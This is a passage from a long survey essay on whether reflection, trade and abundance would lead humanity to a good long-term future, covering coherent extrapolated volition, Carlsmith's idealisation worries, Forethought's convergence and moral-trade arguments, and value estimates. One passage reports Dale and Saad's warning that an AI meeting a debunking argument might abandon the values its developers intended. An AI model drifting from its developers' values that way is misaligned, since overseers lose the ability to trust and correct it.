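Full-information theories keep a person's good connected to the person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in their own good if it can have nothing to do with what moves them. But the more a theory idealises someone, the weaker this connection gets. According to Murphy (1999), David Sobel objected that full information removes limitations that help shape people's capacity to value things as they do. Someone may love research because she does not know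 how it will turn out, and an advisor who already knows every result might struggle to see the appeal.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati raises a related problem about someone choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Each path would make the chooser a different person, who would come to value some of what that path offers. An advisor who knew both lives completely would still need a point of view from which to compare them. Murphy also reports that Rosati doubts the wishes of such an idealised self would have any authority over the actual one.

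Even if each person had a reliable advisor, the advisors might disagree. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes this as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's, which define value by how "we" would respond.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed a way for an AI to idealise everyone at once. The AI would model people's minds and predict how their wishes would change if they:

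- knew more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond
- thought faster, so that they noticed better ways to get what they want
- were more the people they wished they were, so that Fred's hatred of Steve would no longer drive his choices
- had grown up farther together, influencing one another instead of each deciding alone.

People's wishes would also shape the method. The AI would leave out any desire that a person would not want it to count, and could rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that.

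Predicting what a person would want after reflection may not give a clear answer. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other. For example, someone's volition is muddled if they would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if they weren't offered one. Spread and muddle both make the AI less likely to act, as does a large distance between the extrapolated wishes and what the person wants today.

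When people's volitions conflict, the AI acts only where enough of them agree, and otherwise leaves options open for people to decide later. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely.

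He revised part of this two days after writing the rules about agreement. He decided they might suit a finished society but could be a bad starting point, because people who must compromise on everything will struggle to agree to stop compromising. He meant the procedure only to find out what system people would want next. For the same reason, he began with a collective decision instead of giving each person their own wish. A collective could later choose individual control, but separate individuals would have no way to revise the rules between them.

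The proposal could still go badly wrong. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20 per cent of people would be kind after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He refused to rule this out with a list of inalienable rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off, but not change the outcome.

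Coherent extrapolated volition is better at avoiding disasters than at capturing a large share of value. If people's extrapolated wishes agreed on ending disease but not on what to do with distant galaxies, the AI would end disease and leave the galaxies alone. On a linear view, nearly all the achievable value would depend on what people decided later.

### Many ways to reflect

Carlsmith has questioned whether one person has a single set of idealised values. Human beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, so giving someone new information may also change their goals. An idealising procedure has to derive definite values from this mixture, and different procedures may produce different values.

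He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. This version says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that it cannot explain the appeal to him. The alternative is a world of happy puppies. His idealised self may have discovered something precious, or the process that created it may have replaced his values with alien ones. More facts would not settle this, because people disagree about which changes count as learning. For example, a novel that contains no falsehoods might turn altruists into egoists, who would then say that it had taught them something.

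One way to choose an idealisation procedure is to require only full information. But the order in which people read books or have experiences could affect where they end up, and facts alone do not determine how much weight to give an intuition against a simple principle. A second way is to use whatever method the person currently favours, but people are often torn about this too, and someone who trusts their present method completely cannot discover that it is a bad one. A third is to use the method the person would choose after idealisation, but this is circular, like asking a group to pick the best voting system by using the best voting system. The idealised person's approval would also be weak evidence that the method is good, since a brainwashed person may fully approve of the brainwashing.

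Even if ten copies of someone thought for a thousand years before approving each step in that person's reasoning, a hundred copies could think for longer and might disagree, so more checking doesn't settle which conclusions to trust. Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their idealised selves as advisers and take responsibility for deciding which of them to trust.

He also points out that the procedures may give many of the same answers. Probably none of his plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats or fill the universe with helium. The amount of overlap affects how precisely the loss can be estimated. Suppose, with invented figures, that three equally good procedures value a future at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of the best feasible one. The exact share would be indefinite, but all three would imply that the future loses most of the achievable value. If the figures were 0.1, 0.6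 and 0.9, it would also be indefinite whether the future achieves most of that value.

Betting that different reflection procedures converge may be safe for people who have little idea what they value, because if the procedures do not converge, none of their results is a mistake. But someone with firm convictions could give up what they care about most for the result of an arbitrary procedure.

### Reasons to expect agreement

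Forethought asks whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to act on it. The motivation must be to do whatever is best, so a campaigner against poverty who would carry on after learning that something else was better does not count.

Optimists can point out that many moral disputes are really about consequences. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different effects on society. Other disputes rest on errors of reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Better evidence should reduce both kinds of disagreement, and AI could supply a great deal of it. AI could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares the greatest philosophers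 to dogs walking on their hind legs, has suggested that people make slow progress in philosophy because their brains are badly suited to it.

Some historical trends are also encouraging. Over the past few centuries, prevailing views on slavery, civil rights, democracy and the treatment of women have improved. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago. Patience may also give altruists an advantage, as Christiano expected, because people who want to help others in the distant future have more reason to save and invest.

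Forethought thinks these considerations have some force but do not make convergence likely. People with very different moral views agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, the remaining decisions will be about how to use them. People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If nobody needed their neighbours' approval, beliefs might vary more.

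People may also agree today because they have not thought much about their values. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. If each step is random and nothing draws them towards the same place, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them about ten times as far apart. If each step instead took both of them a tenth of the remaining way to a common point, a gap of 100 metres would shrink to about 12 after twenty steps. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether good arguments pull people together in this way.

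Judging moral progress by modern values also guarantees that some of history will look like progress, since those values are the ones that prevailed. Modern values might have been less individualistic if the industrial revolution had begun in China. They might also depend on economic conditions that AI will end, such as the need for human workers. On some moral views, the record is mixed. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. A total utilitarian might also regret the fall in family size, because the United States would now have over a billion people enjoying its prosperity if American women had continued to have at least four children on average.

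People who suffered discrimination helped to end it by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens and people who will never exist cannot do this, and companies might design digital minds that never complain. A contented society could lose the most value in these cases. Past progress was not mere luck, however, and these examples give more reason to doubt that people would agree completely than to doubt that arguments can improve their values.

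### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Careful thinkers could then come to agree by discovering those truths, which is why Forethought considers convergence more likely if realism is correct. But the truths may not resemble what people already want. Most people may find them bizarre, and may understand them without wanting to act on them.

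Whether moral understanding would change people's behaviour depends on how moral belief relates to motivation. Internalists think that sincerely believing an act is wrong makes a person at least somewhat averse to it. People who suspect that they have demanding moral obligations would then have a reason to avoid learning about them, much as someone might avoid a lecture on giving to charity. Externalists think that a person can believe an act is wrong without feeling any aversion to it. If they are right, everyone might agree that they ought to give their money away but still keep it.

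This argument shows that moral realism does not guarantee good behaviour, but it includes no estimate of how likely the moral truth is to be very different from common-sense morality. If the two were close, people would have far less trouble acting on the moral truth.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, which in its simplest version says that an outcome is better if the speaker prefers it. People's preferences differ, partly because each person cares more about their own starvation than about a stranger's. A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to idealised preferences, which could be the same for everyone if there were one correct way to idealise them. But someone who doubts that there are objective moral standards has little reason to believe in an objective standard for reflection. If people choose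 their own methods of reflection, they may reach different values.

Forethought calls the choices that facts and logic leave open "free parameters". Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on:

- what pleasure is
- which brains or computers produce it most efficiently
- which of the vast range of possible experiences is best.

Others would also have to settle how to weigh different goods against one another, and exactly how quickly the value of each good levels off. They would have to make choices about reflection itself, such as how far to let it take them from their present views. Humans share many preferences, but evolution gave them no shared preference about experiences that no human can have. Forethought compares the required agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

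How much this matters depends on the shape of the value function. Suppose two people disagree slightly on several parameters, and following the second person's view on any one of them would lose a tenth of the value by the first person's standards. If the effects multiply, ten disagreements leave 35 per cent of the value and fifty leave about half of one per cent. If the effects are averaged instead, 90 per cent remains however many disagreements there are. The argument is therefore strong for someone who already accepts that mostly-great futures are a tiny share of possible futures, but weak for an easygoing liberal, who thinks that many different ways of settling the parameters would produce excellent futures.

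### Who might converge with whom

Forethought describes three possibilities, all assuming good conditions for reflection. In one, almost no people with different starting preferences reach the same values. In another, humans generally agree with each other but not with AIs or aliens. In the third, a fairly high proportion of humans, AIs and aliens reach the same values and want to act on them.

Many people expect that humans would come to share the same values on reflection, but that other kinds of mind would not. Forethought thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because the preferences humans share are too vague to single out a narrow set of values. If something stronger led humans to agree, such as better arguments for the correct view or experiences whose goodness is evident to anyone who has them, it could lead other kinds of mind to the same values. Both arguments assume that the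 set of values is narrow. Humans could agree on a broader set because of tastes that an AI lacks.

Forethought uses a calculation to argue against the view that, if people's values won't converge, each person should seek as much power as possible. Suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to have one hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. Spending your life increasing your power a hundredfold might raise that fraction to about a millionth. Suppose instead that convergence is broad, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that a future in which it survives would have a tenth of the best feasible value on average. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add a millionth of the best feasible value, and Forethought thinks a dedicated person could do better.

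The comparison favours cooperation for almost everyone, but much less clearly for a politician or company director who could realistically gain control of a large part of the world. Forethought makes an exception for people who can enormously multiply their power. MacAskill also gives a more personal reason to focus on broad convergence. He thinks he would care less about the cosmic future if it turned out that nobody converged. This reason doesn't apply to someone who would care just as much either way.

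### Whether evolution discredits human values

The origin of human nature matters to any hope that our shared nature would lead people to the same values on reflection. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth. They compare learning this to learning that someone gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The trees might still be native there, but you would no longer have a good reason to think so.

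Philosophers have used some of these arguments against giving one's own interests special weight, wanting wrongdoers to suffer, and favouring one's own species. Most people's preferences would change drastically if they accepted all three conclusions. A system that satisfied their present preferences could then lose a great deal of value by their revised standards.

Debunking might also help people agree. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism but not universal benevolence. If everyone gave up their selfish and tribal values for this reason, they would have fewer values left to disagree about. But benevolent people could still disagree about what makes a life go well and how many people to create, and so aim for very different futures.

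More ambitious arguments cast doubt on all moral values. In the most extreme version, human values are so mistaken that nobody can correct them or even guess what the right ones are. Telling an AI to follow the true moral theory would not avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction also relies on a human value judgement. Nor could anyone estimate how much value people were losing. Dale and Saad consider arguments against all moral values the least plausible, since people may reasonably reject an argument that would overturn so much of what they believe.

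They also distinguish between debunking arguments by how wrong people would be if each argument were correct. Human moral ideas might be roughly right but a little parochial, in which case following them could lead to an outcome that is tolerable but not the best. If the ideas are much more deeply mistaken, following them could be a moral catastrophe, though perhaps one no worse than those people already cause.

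One response is constructivism, defended by the philosopher Sharon Street, which holds that moral facts result from applying a certain procedure to people's own attitudes. If so, evolution could not have led people away from an independent moral truth, because there is none. But a species with a different history would have different attitudes and therefore different moral facts, so constructivism gives aliens or AIs no reason to share human values.

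An unsound argument can still change someone's values. Dale and Saad warn that an AI that encounters a debunking argument might abandon the values its developers intended. People could do the same. Long reflection would expose them to more bad arguments as well as more good ones, so their values would improve only if they could tell the difference.

### What surveys and experiments can test

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about their beliefs. According to Forethought, it shows that as societies industrialise and then move into knowledge-based work, they tend to become less traditional and more secular, and to shift their emphasis from survival to self-expression. Yet a 2024 article on the subject by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev is titled *Worldwide divergence of values*.

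Countries' values can move in the same direction while growing further apart. If tolerance rose from 40 to 70 on some scale in one country and from 30 to 40 in another, both would have become more tolerant, but the gap between them would have tripled. A trend in the average is therefore poor evidence of convergence. Differences between countries are also poor evidence of what people would think after reflection, since most people change their minds for reasons other than reflection, such as growing richer or moving to a city.

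Experiments in which people reconsider their choices provide more direct evidence. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants that a lottery choice broke a rule they had accepted, the participants most often changed the choice, but sometimes they dropped the rule or kept both. People can resolve the same kind of inconsistency in opposite ways, as expected from the argument about free parameters. But the participants had only a short session to think about small sums of money, and with more time they might have agreed more.

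Researchers could also compare people's opinions before and after an informed discussion, measuring the gap between groups as well as the average change. Suppose two groups rate a policy 3 and 7 out of 10. If discussion moves them to 4 and 8, both opinions have changed but the gap hasn't. If it moves them to 4.5 and 5.5, the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1, but perhaps partly because people wanted to get on with others in the room. Asking them again in private some weeks later would help show how far they had actually been persuaded. Even a lasting effect on a policy dispute would be weak evidence about whether people would agree on population ethics or the best possible experience.

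### Whether people would follow their idealised selves

Even if reflection would lead everyone to the same excellent values, people might refuse to reflect or ignore the result. Forethought suspects that most people today would be confused by the idea of discovering what is truly good, expect their views to survive any amount of reflection, or see their idealised self as an unappealing stranger. Few people buying a birthday present for their partner would change their plans even if they suspected that countless years of ethical thought would lead them to give the money to people who needed it more.

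Others might reflect only within limits. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their shared aims, not whether those aims are wrong. People could use AI advisers in the same way, to work out the implications of a religion or of environmentalism without questioning it. Selfish people could just ask for help getting more of what they already want.

An idealised self could try to explain its reasons, but an argument that would convince someone after a million years of reflection may not convince them in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE why online privacy matters. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because people can change their values gradually. Someone might accept a hundred small changes, each for reasons she understood, and end up with values that would have horrified her at the start.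 However, a skilled manipulator could also change her values in small steps.

Yudkowsky accepts that friends should stop well short of this. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should overrule him and claim to be acting on his behalf. But giving people a veto over the distant future is also risky. Yudkowsky imagines that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified to see their country in 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects some features of any very good future to shock people today, so a Last Judge who rejected everything shocking might reject the best outcomes.

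People may also run out of time to reflect. Lock-in happens when an early decision fixes the future in a way later generations can't change. A government or company that gained lasting control before its leaders had reflected could make their present preferences permanent. A thousand years later, everyone might agree that those preferences were wrong and still be unable to act. Forethought lists other obstacles, including false ideas that spread more easily than true ones and competition so intense that nobody really chooses where society goes. Lock-in would also cut short the slow growth of patient altruists' wealth. Partial agreement combined with bargaining requires less of people than full convergence does, but they would still need to have choices left to make.

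Keeping every option open forever also has dangers. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity's first collective decision might be a permanent bill of rights that would bind even descendants who had changed their minds, because people would rather have no descendants than let certain things happen to them. A permanent ban on torture might be worth the loss of flexibility, but a generation that felt just as certain in 1800 could have permanently banned interracial marriage.

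## How much abundance and trade can recover

Even if reflection leaves most people with the wrong values, those who reach the right ones might still secure most of the achievable value through trade. Forethought compares them to a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, and some owners refuse to sell, but he can acquire most of the coins because most owners would rather have his money. People who care a great deal about distant galaxies could similarly trade for them with people who hardly care. Forethought considers such bargains the most likely route to a mostly-great future if such futures are a narrow target. Those with the right values could be a small minority, though Forethought assumes they number at least one in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

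### Whether the rich run out of selfish wants

Growing wealth might help even without bargaining. Most people want things for themselves and also care a little about others, and their selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner. Suppose Maria gets √x units of satisfaction from spending x dollars a year on herself, and 0.001 units from every dollar she spends on others. An extra dollar spent on herself adds 1/(2√x) units, which falls to 0.001 when x reaches $250,000. She therefore spends her first $250,000 each year on herself and the rest on others. If she cared half as much about others, the threshold would be $1 million.

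| Yearly income | Share spent on others | Share if she cares half as much |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0% | 0% |
| $1 million | 75% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 99.98% | 99.9% |

At very high incomes, how strongly a person cares about others hardly matters, as long as they care somewhat. Forethought expects that the people who decide how society goes after AI has automated the economy will be millions or even billions of times richer than people today.

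Today's billionaires do not behave like the bottom row of the table. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Both the income and the giving are rough estimates. The giving figure is about a quarter of the $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022, because billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. The income depends on the assumed return, so the share given would be about 10 per cent at a return of 3 per cent and about 4.5 per cent at a return of 7 per cent.

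A more serious problem is that billionaires reinvest most of their income. Their donations may be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. A founder who keeps her shares has not yet decided whether to spend the money on herself or give it away. The 6 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the very rich still have selfish wants to satisfy, and Forethought treats it as weak. But there is little sign that people give away a larger share as they get richer, and within rich countries the share may even fall.

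Selfish wants may also be unlimited. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want ever more copies of themselves, or want to collect galaxies. Rivals who each want the larger galactic art installation can use up any amount of wealth. Ideological wants can be just as open-ended, such as a believer's wish for as many worshippers as possible for one particular god. The argument from abundance supports the claim that most resources will go to whichever wants diminish most slowly as they are met, but it doesn't guarantee that those wants will be altruistic.

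### Trade between people with different morals

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because the parties have different moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and her friend Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

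Trade can work even between opponents. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead, which they both support. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, formalises such deals, distinguishing people's moral tastes from their tastes in consumption, and argues that the deals can turn a zero-sum conflict into one where both sides gain.

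People rarely make these deals now. During the 2000 US presidential election, thousands of people posted offers on websites that helped Ralph Nader's supporters in swing states swap votes with Al Gore's supporters in safe ones. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the money to charity. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

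Trust is a larger obstacle than the law. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating bacon in private, which she could partly check. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which even Paul may not know. Ord calls this second kind counterfactual trust, and points out that contracts can't provide it. Trade can also create bad incentives, since a man who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop.

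Ord doubts that moral trade could bring gains as large as those of ordinary trade, which made cities and technology possible. Forethought is more hopeful about a future with superintelligent AI, because AI systems could easily search for deals on everyone's behalf and might make contracts that nobody can break. That would address most of the obstacles, but not counterfactual trust, which is confidence that the other side would have acted differently without the deal. Better predictions of what people would otherwise have done might help, though someone who expects such predictions has a reason to behave badly in advance.

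### Dividing twenty billion galaxies

How much trade recovers depends mainly on whether the parties want the same resources. Suppose a majority has 99.9 per cent of the world's power and a minority has 0.1 per cent, and each starts with that share of every reachable galaxy. The majority wants a common-sense utopia that fills the Milky Way and has no use for anything further away. The minority holds the total view and values all 20 billion galaxies equally.

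Without trade, the minority gets 0.1 per cent of what it could have had. But it can offer its thousandth of the Milky Way in exchange for the majority's share of all the other galaxies. The majority then has all of the one galaxy it wanted, and the minority has everything else, which it sees as all but one part in 20 billion of the achievable value. Forethought uses a similar example to show that a small group might get nearly everything it wants without persuading anyone. The minority would have to give up more if the majority cared even slightly about distant space, for instance because some of its members wanted to keep other galaxies untouched.

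Now suppose that the majority also values every galaxy equally, but each group wants to fill the galaxies with something the other considers worthless. One group can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it, so no exchange of galaxies can help both. The majority ends up with 99.9 per cent of the best outcome by its own standards and the minority with 0.1 per cent. If the minority has the right values, almost all value is lost, even if people can trade freely.

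A hybrid good could recover much of the lost value in this case. In Forethought's example, hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose the two groups have equal power and each considers a galaxy of such beings 90 per cent as good as its own ideal. If they fill every galaxy with these beings, each group gets 90 per cent of the value it could have had, instead of the 50 per cent it would get if they split the galaxies equally.

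A small minority gains much less from the same hybrid, because the majority loses a tenth of a galaxy's value for each galaxy it converts to the hybrid. If the majority must end up no worse off than it began, the minority's best possible results are as follows.

| Value of the hybrid to each group, relative to its ideal | Result for each of two equal groups | Best result for a 0.1% minority |
|---|---|---|
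| 50% or less | 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 9.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

If a hybrid is 90 per cent as good as the ideal by each group's standards, the minority gets nine times its starting share but still loses over 99 per cent of the achievable value. To do much better, it needs a hybrid that is almost perfect by the majority's standards. Such hybrids are most plausible when the two groups care about different features of the same thing, as when one values bliss and the other wisdom. They are least plausible when value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, because even a small departure from a group's ideal then loses most of what that group cares about.

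Groups with similar values may have less to trade than groups with very different ones. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but pray to different gods, no act of worship will serve them both. Either might still find a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. People can also gain from trade when they have different preferences about risk, when benefits arrive, or where in space their resources are. Someone who wants to help people alive today might give up a claim on a remote galaxy in exchange for money now.

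It is hard to guess how much the right values would control after all this, but Forethought offers a rough figure for the case where those values are linear. People with the right altruistic preferences might be ten times as common among those with roughly linear preferences of any kind as in the whole population. So if one person in 1,000 has the right values, they would be about 1 per cent of those still competing for distant galaxies once everyone else had traded away their claims. Assuming equal wealth and no good hybrids, they would capture about 1 per cent of the achievable value. To capture half, they would have to make up about one in 20 of the population.

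### Goods that many people value a little

People whose main aims are incompatible may still share a minor one. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", the essay's term for something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and places almost no value on simulations of anyone else.

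Each person acting alone chooses simulations. If everyone switches, each gives up one galaxy worth 1,000 units to them and gets a million galaxies worth 1 unit each, which leaves them a thousand times better off by their own standards. People gain from switching together whenever their number exceeds the ratio by which they prefer their private good. These gains keep growing as more people take part, whereas two groups of equal power can at best double their value through hybrids.

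A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it. Poverty relief in a distant country is one example. The idea goes back to Milton Friedman, and Paul Christiano named it. In the essay's example, $100 trillion is available and people value basic comforts (with diminishing returns), simulations of themselves, and consensium.

| Who decides | Comforts | Simulations | Consensium |
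|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

These people value a dollar of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium, but once they can act together, they choose to spend 99 per cent of the world's wealth on consensium.

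People would find it hard to act together, because each would do even better by letting everyone else pay. One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign. If it requires every signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires fewer, people hope that enough others will sign without them. In the essay's model, 1,000 people value a dollar of consensium at 1 per cent of a dollar of simulations, and a contract that needs 90 per cent of them to sign succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.001 per cent, everyone would receive about $900 of value for each dollar paid, but the contract has one chance in 100,000 of taking effect. People could even alter their own minds to stop caring about consensium and so avoid paying for it.

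Forethought therefore favours sharing power widely under governments that can tax people to pay for goods they vote for. A drawback is that the taxes also fall on people who don't want those goods. Another possible solution is evidential cooperation in large worlds. The idea is that if the universe contains many distant agents who reason alike, one agent's choice to fund shared goods is evidence that the others will fund them too. This would remove the temptation to let others pay, and could work even under a single ruler, but only for agents who accept an unusual decision theory.

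The result also depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes regardless of how much good the money would do, and people who do this would not spend more on consensium if a deal made it cheaper. Sharing power can also leave less for shared goods. Suppose each person first wants one unit of resources for themselves and cares only slightly about anything else. With 100 units in total, a single ruler would keep one and could spend 99 on shared goods, while ten people would keep ten and could spend at most 90.

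People may also agree on things that aren't valuable. A large coalition might pay for cruel punishments or empty nature reserves. Someone who values a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people on Earth.

### How the gains could be lost

Threats could make bargaining harmful. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice could demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat animals. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, either party can refuse and be no worse off.

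If people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats, and a unit of bad cancels exactly one unit of good, the future still has 98 per cent of its potential value. If bads count ten times as much as goods, 89 per cent remains, and if they count 100 times as much, the future is worse than extinction. Threats that nobody carries out can also do damage, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to those who do. Forethought hasn't studied threats in depth and notes that little public research on them exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage them. It isn't sure any legal system could reliably prevent threats, since existing blackmail laws don't cover every threat that would destroy value.

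Contracts also need someone to enforce them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a future of "galactic anarchy", in which settlers found whatever societies they like and no government protects property or enforces agreements between them. It proposes surveillance by superintelligent AI as a solution. A minority that bought most of the galaxies by contract would own little if its neighbours could ignore the contract, and human owners would be in the same position if powerful AI systems did not respect human property.

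Concentrated power is a barrier to trade even when everyone keeps their promises, because people with no power have nothing to trade. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the right values and rulers are a random sample of humanity. The chance that at least one ruler has the right values is about 1 per cent with ten rulers and 63 per cent with 1,000, and it is almost certain with 10,000. Real rulers are not a random sample, so the chance could be higher or lower, but a large group is more likely than a small one to include somebody who would trade for what the rest neglect.

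When power is shared by majority vote, the majority may ban things it doesn't value, even when a minority values them highly and they do little harm. Forethought suggests that bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries are an example. In the galaxy bargain, if the majority voted to forbid the kind of life the minority wanted to create, the minority's share would fall from nearly everything to nothing. The majority would gain almost nothing from the ban, so the minority might be able to offer it something in return for dropping the ban, but only if the constitution lets people trade votes or rights.

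A bargain may be easier to reach early. While people are still fairly poor by cosmic standards, they mostly want comfort and security for themselves, and a deal that provides these could leave distant galaxies to those who care about them. Once people are rich enough to take comfort for granted, they may start to want galaxies themselves, and the same deal will not satisfy them. People who don't yet know what they will value after reflection may also find it easier to agree on a fair procedure. But an early bargain would bind people to terms they accepted before they had reflected, and those terms would depend on how power was distributed at the time.

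### Which moral views would end up satisfied

Forethought combines these points by asking, for each form the correct moral view might take, whether trade would produce a mostly-great future. The answers depend on whether people carry out threats on a small but meaningful scale.

| If the correct view is | With some threats carried out | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, subtracting bads from goods before applying the ceiling, with bads not weighing heavily | Likely | Likely |
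| The same, but with bads weighing heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, with separate limits on goods and bads | Unlikely, and possibly worse than extinction | Likely |
| Linear, with bads not weighing heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
| Linear, with bads weighing heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

Without threats, bounded views can be largely satisfied because doing so takes few resources. A society could set aside a small fraction of its resources for each bounded view and leave the rest to people with linear views, who would lose very little. Forethought recommends doing this, although the benefit depends on how one compares value between views that cap it and views that do not.

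The third row looks too hopeful, because preventing threats would remove only one of several causes of failure. On that view, a single bad star system can halve the value of the future. A settler might create one by mistreating digital minds out of indifference, or by torturing wrongdoers because he believes they deserve it. People who hold the view could pay such settlers to stop, but they would have to find and persuade almost every one of them.

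### Whether self-interest would be enough

All of this assumes that somebody is aiming at what is good. An optimist might reply that nobody has to. Humanity is far richer than it was a few centuries ago, although hardly anyone was trying to enrich humanity. People wanted wealth for themselves and their families, and got it by working and trading with others. If people come to understand what is truly good for them, the same process might make the future nearly as good as it could be.

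This could work on some moral views. Suppose the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it, and anyone who has a truly good experience can recognise it as good. Selfish people would then seek the same excellent experiences that an altruist would want them to have. Forethought thinks these views have some merit but that nobody should be confident in either. Even if both are correct, the best experiences may be open only to minds very unlike ours. A bat cannot learn what it is like to be human and remain a bat. Similarly, people might have to create other beings who could have the best experiences, and self-interest would give them no reason to do so.

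The comparison with wealth also fails in other ways. Traders get rich by selling to customers who can pay, but people who do not exist yet cannot pay anyone to create them. Digital servants are in an even worse position, because their owners may profit from giving them poor lives. If nature or beauty has value apart from anyone's enjoyment of it, self-interest will not fully protect that value. And while everyone can see why money is useful, people may not know what is good for them, or may not want it. If hedonism is true, the best thing for a person might be to become a machine for producing bliss, which many people would refuse.

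Some valuable things are useful for almost any purpose, so people will produce them whatever their goals are. Knowledge is the clearest example, and living things and great feats of engineering may be others. But people who want something only as a means stop when they have enough of it. Forethought compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who wants to be well read. Bob will buy many books, but Alice will end up with far more.

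## Estimates of the total share captured

A few writers have estimated, as a single figure, how much of the achievable value humanity would capture if it survived and stayed in charge. MacAskill has given several such estimates since 2022, and Forethought explains why he changed his mind. Christiano gave one in *Why might the future be good?*, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave another in an online discussion of what aligned AI would be worth. Mia Taylor and MacAskill published a more detailed estimate in January 2026, in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*.

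| Estimate | Share captured | What counts as 100% |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2022 | Under 1% | What the future might be |
| MacAskill, 2025 | 5–10% | What the future might be |
| Christiano, 2013 | About 10% | A future run on Christiano's own values |
| Greenblatt | About 67% | A future that Greenblatt controlled |
| Taylor, 2026 | 14–27% | The best achievable future |
| MacAskill, 2026 | 4.3–6.8% | The best achievable future |

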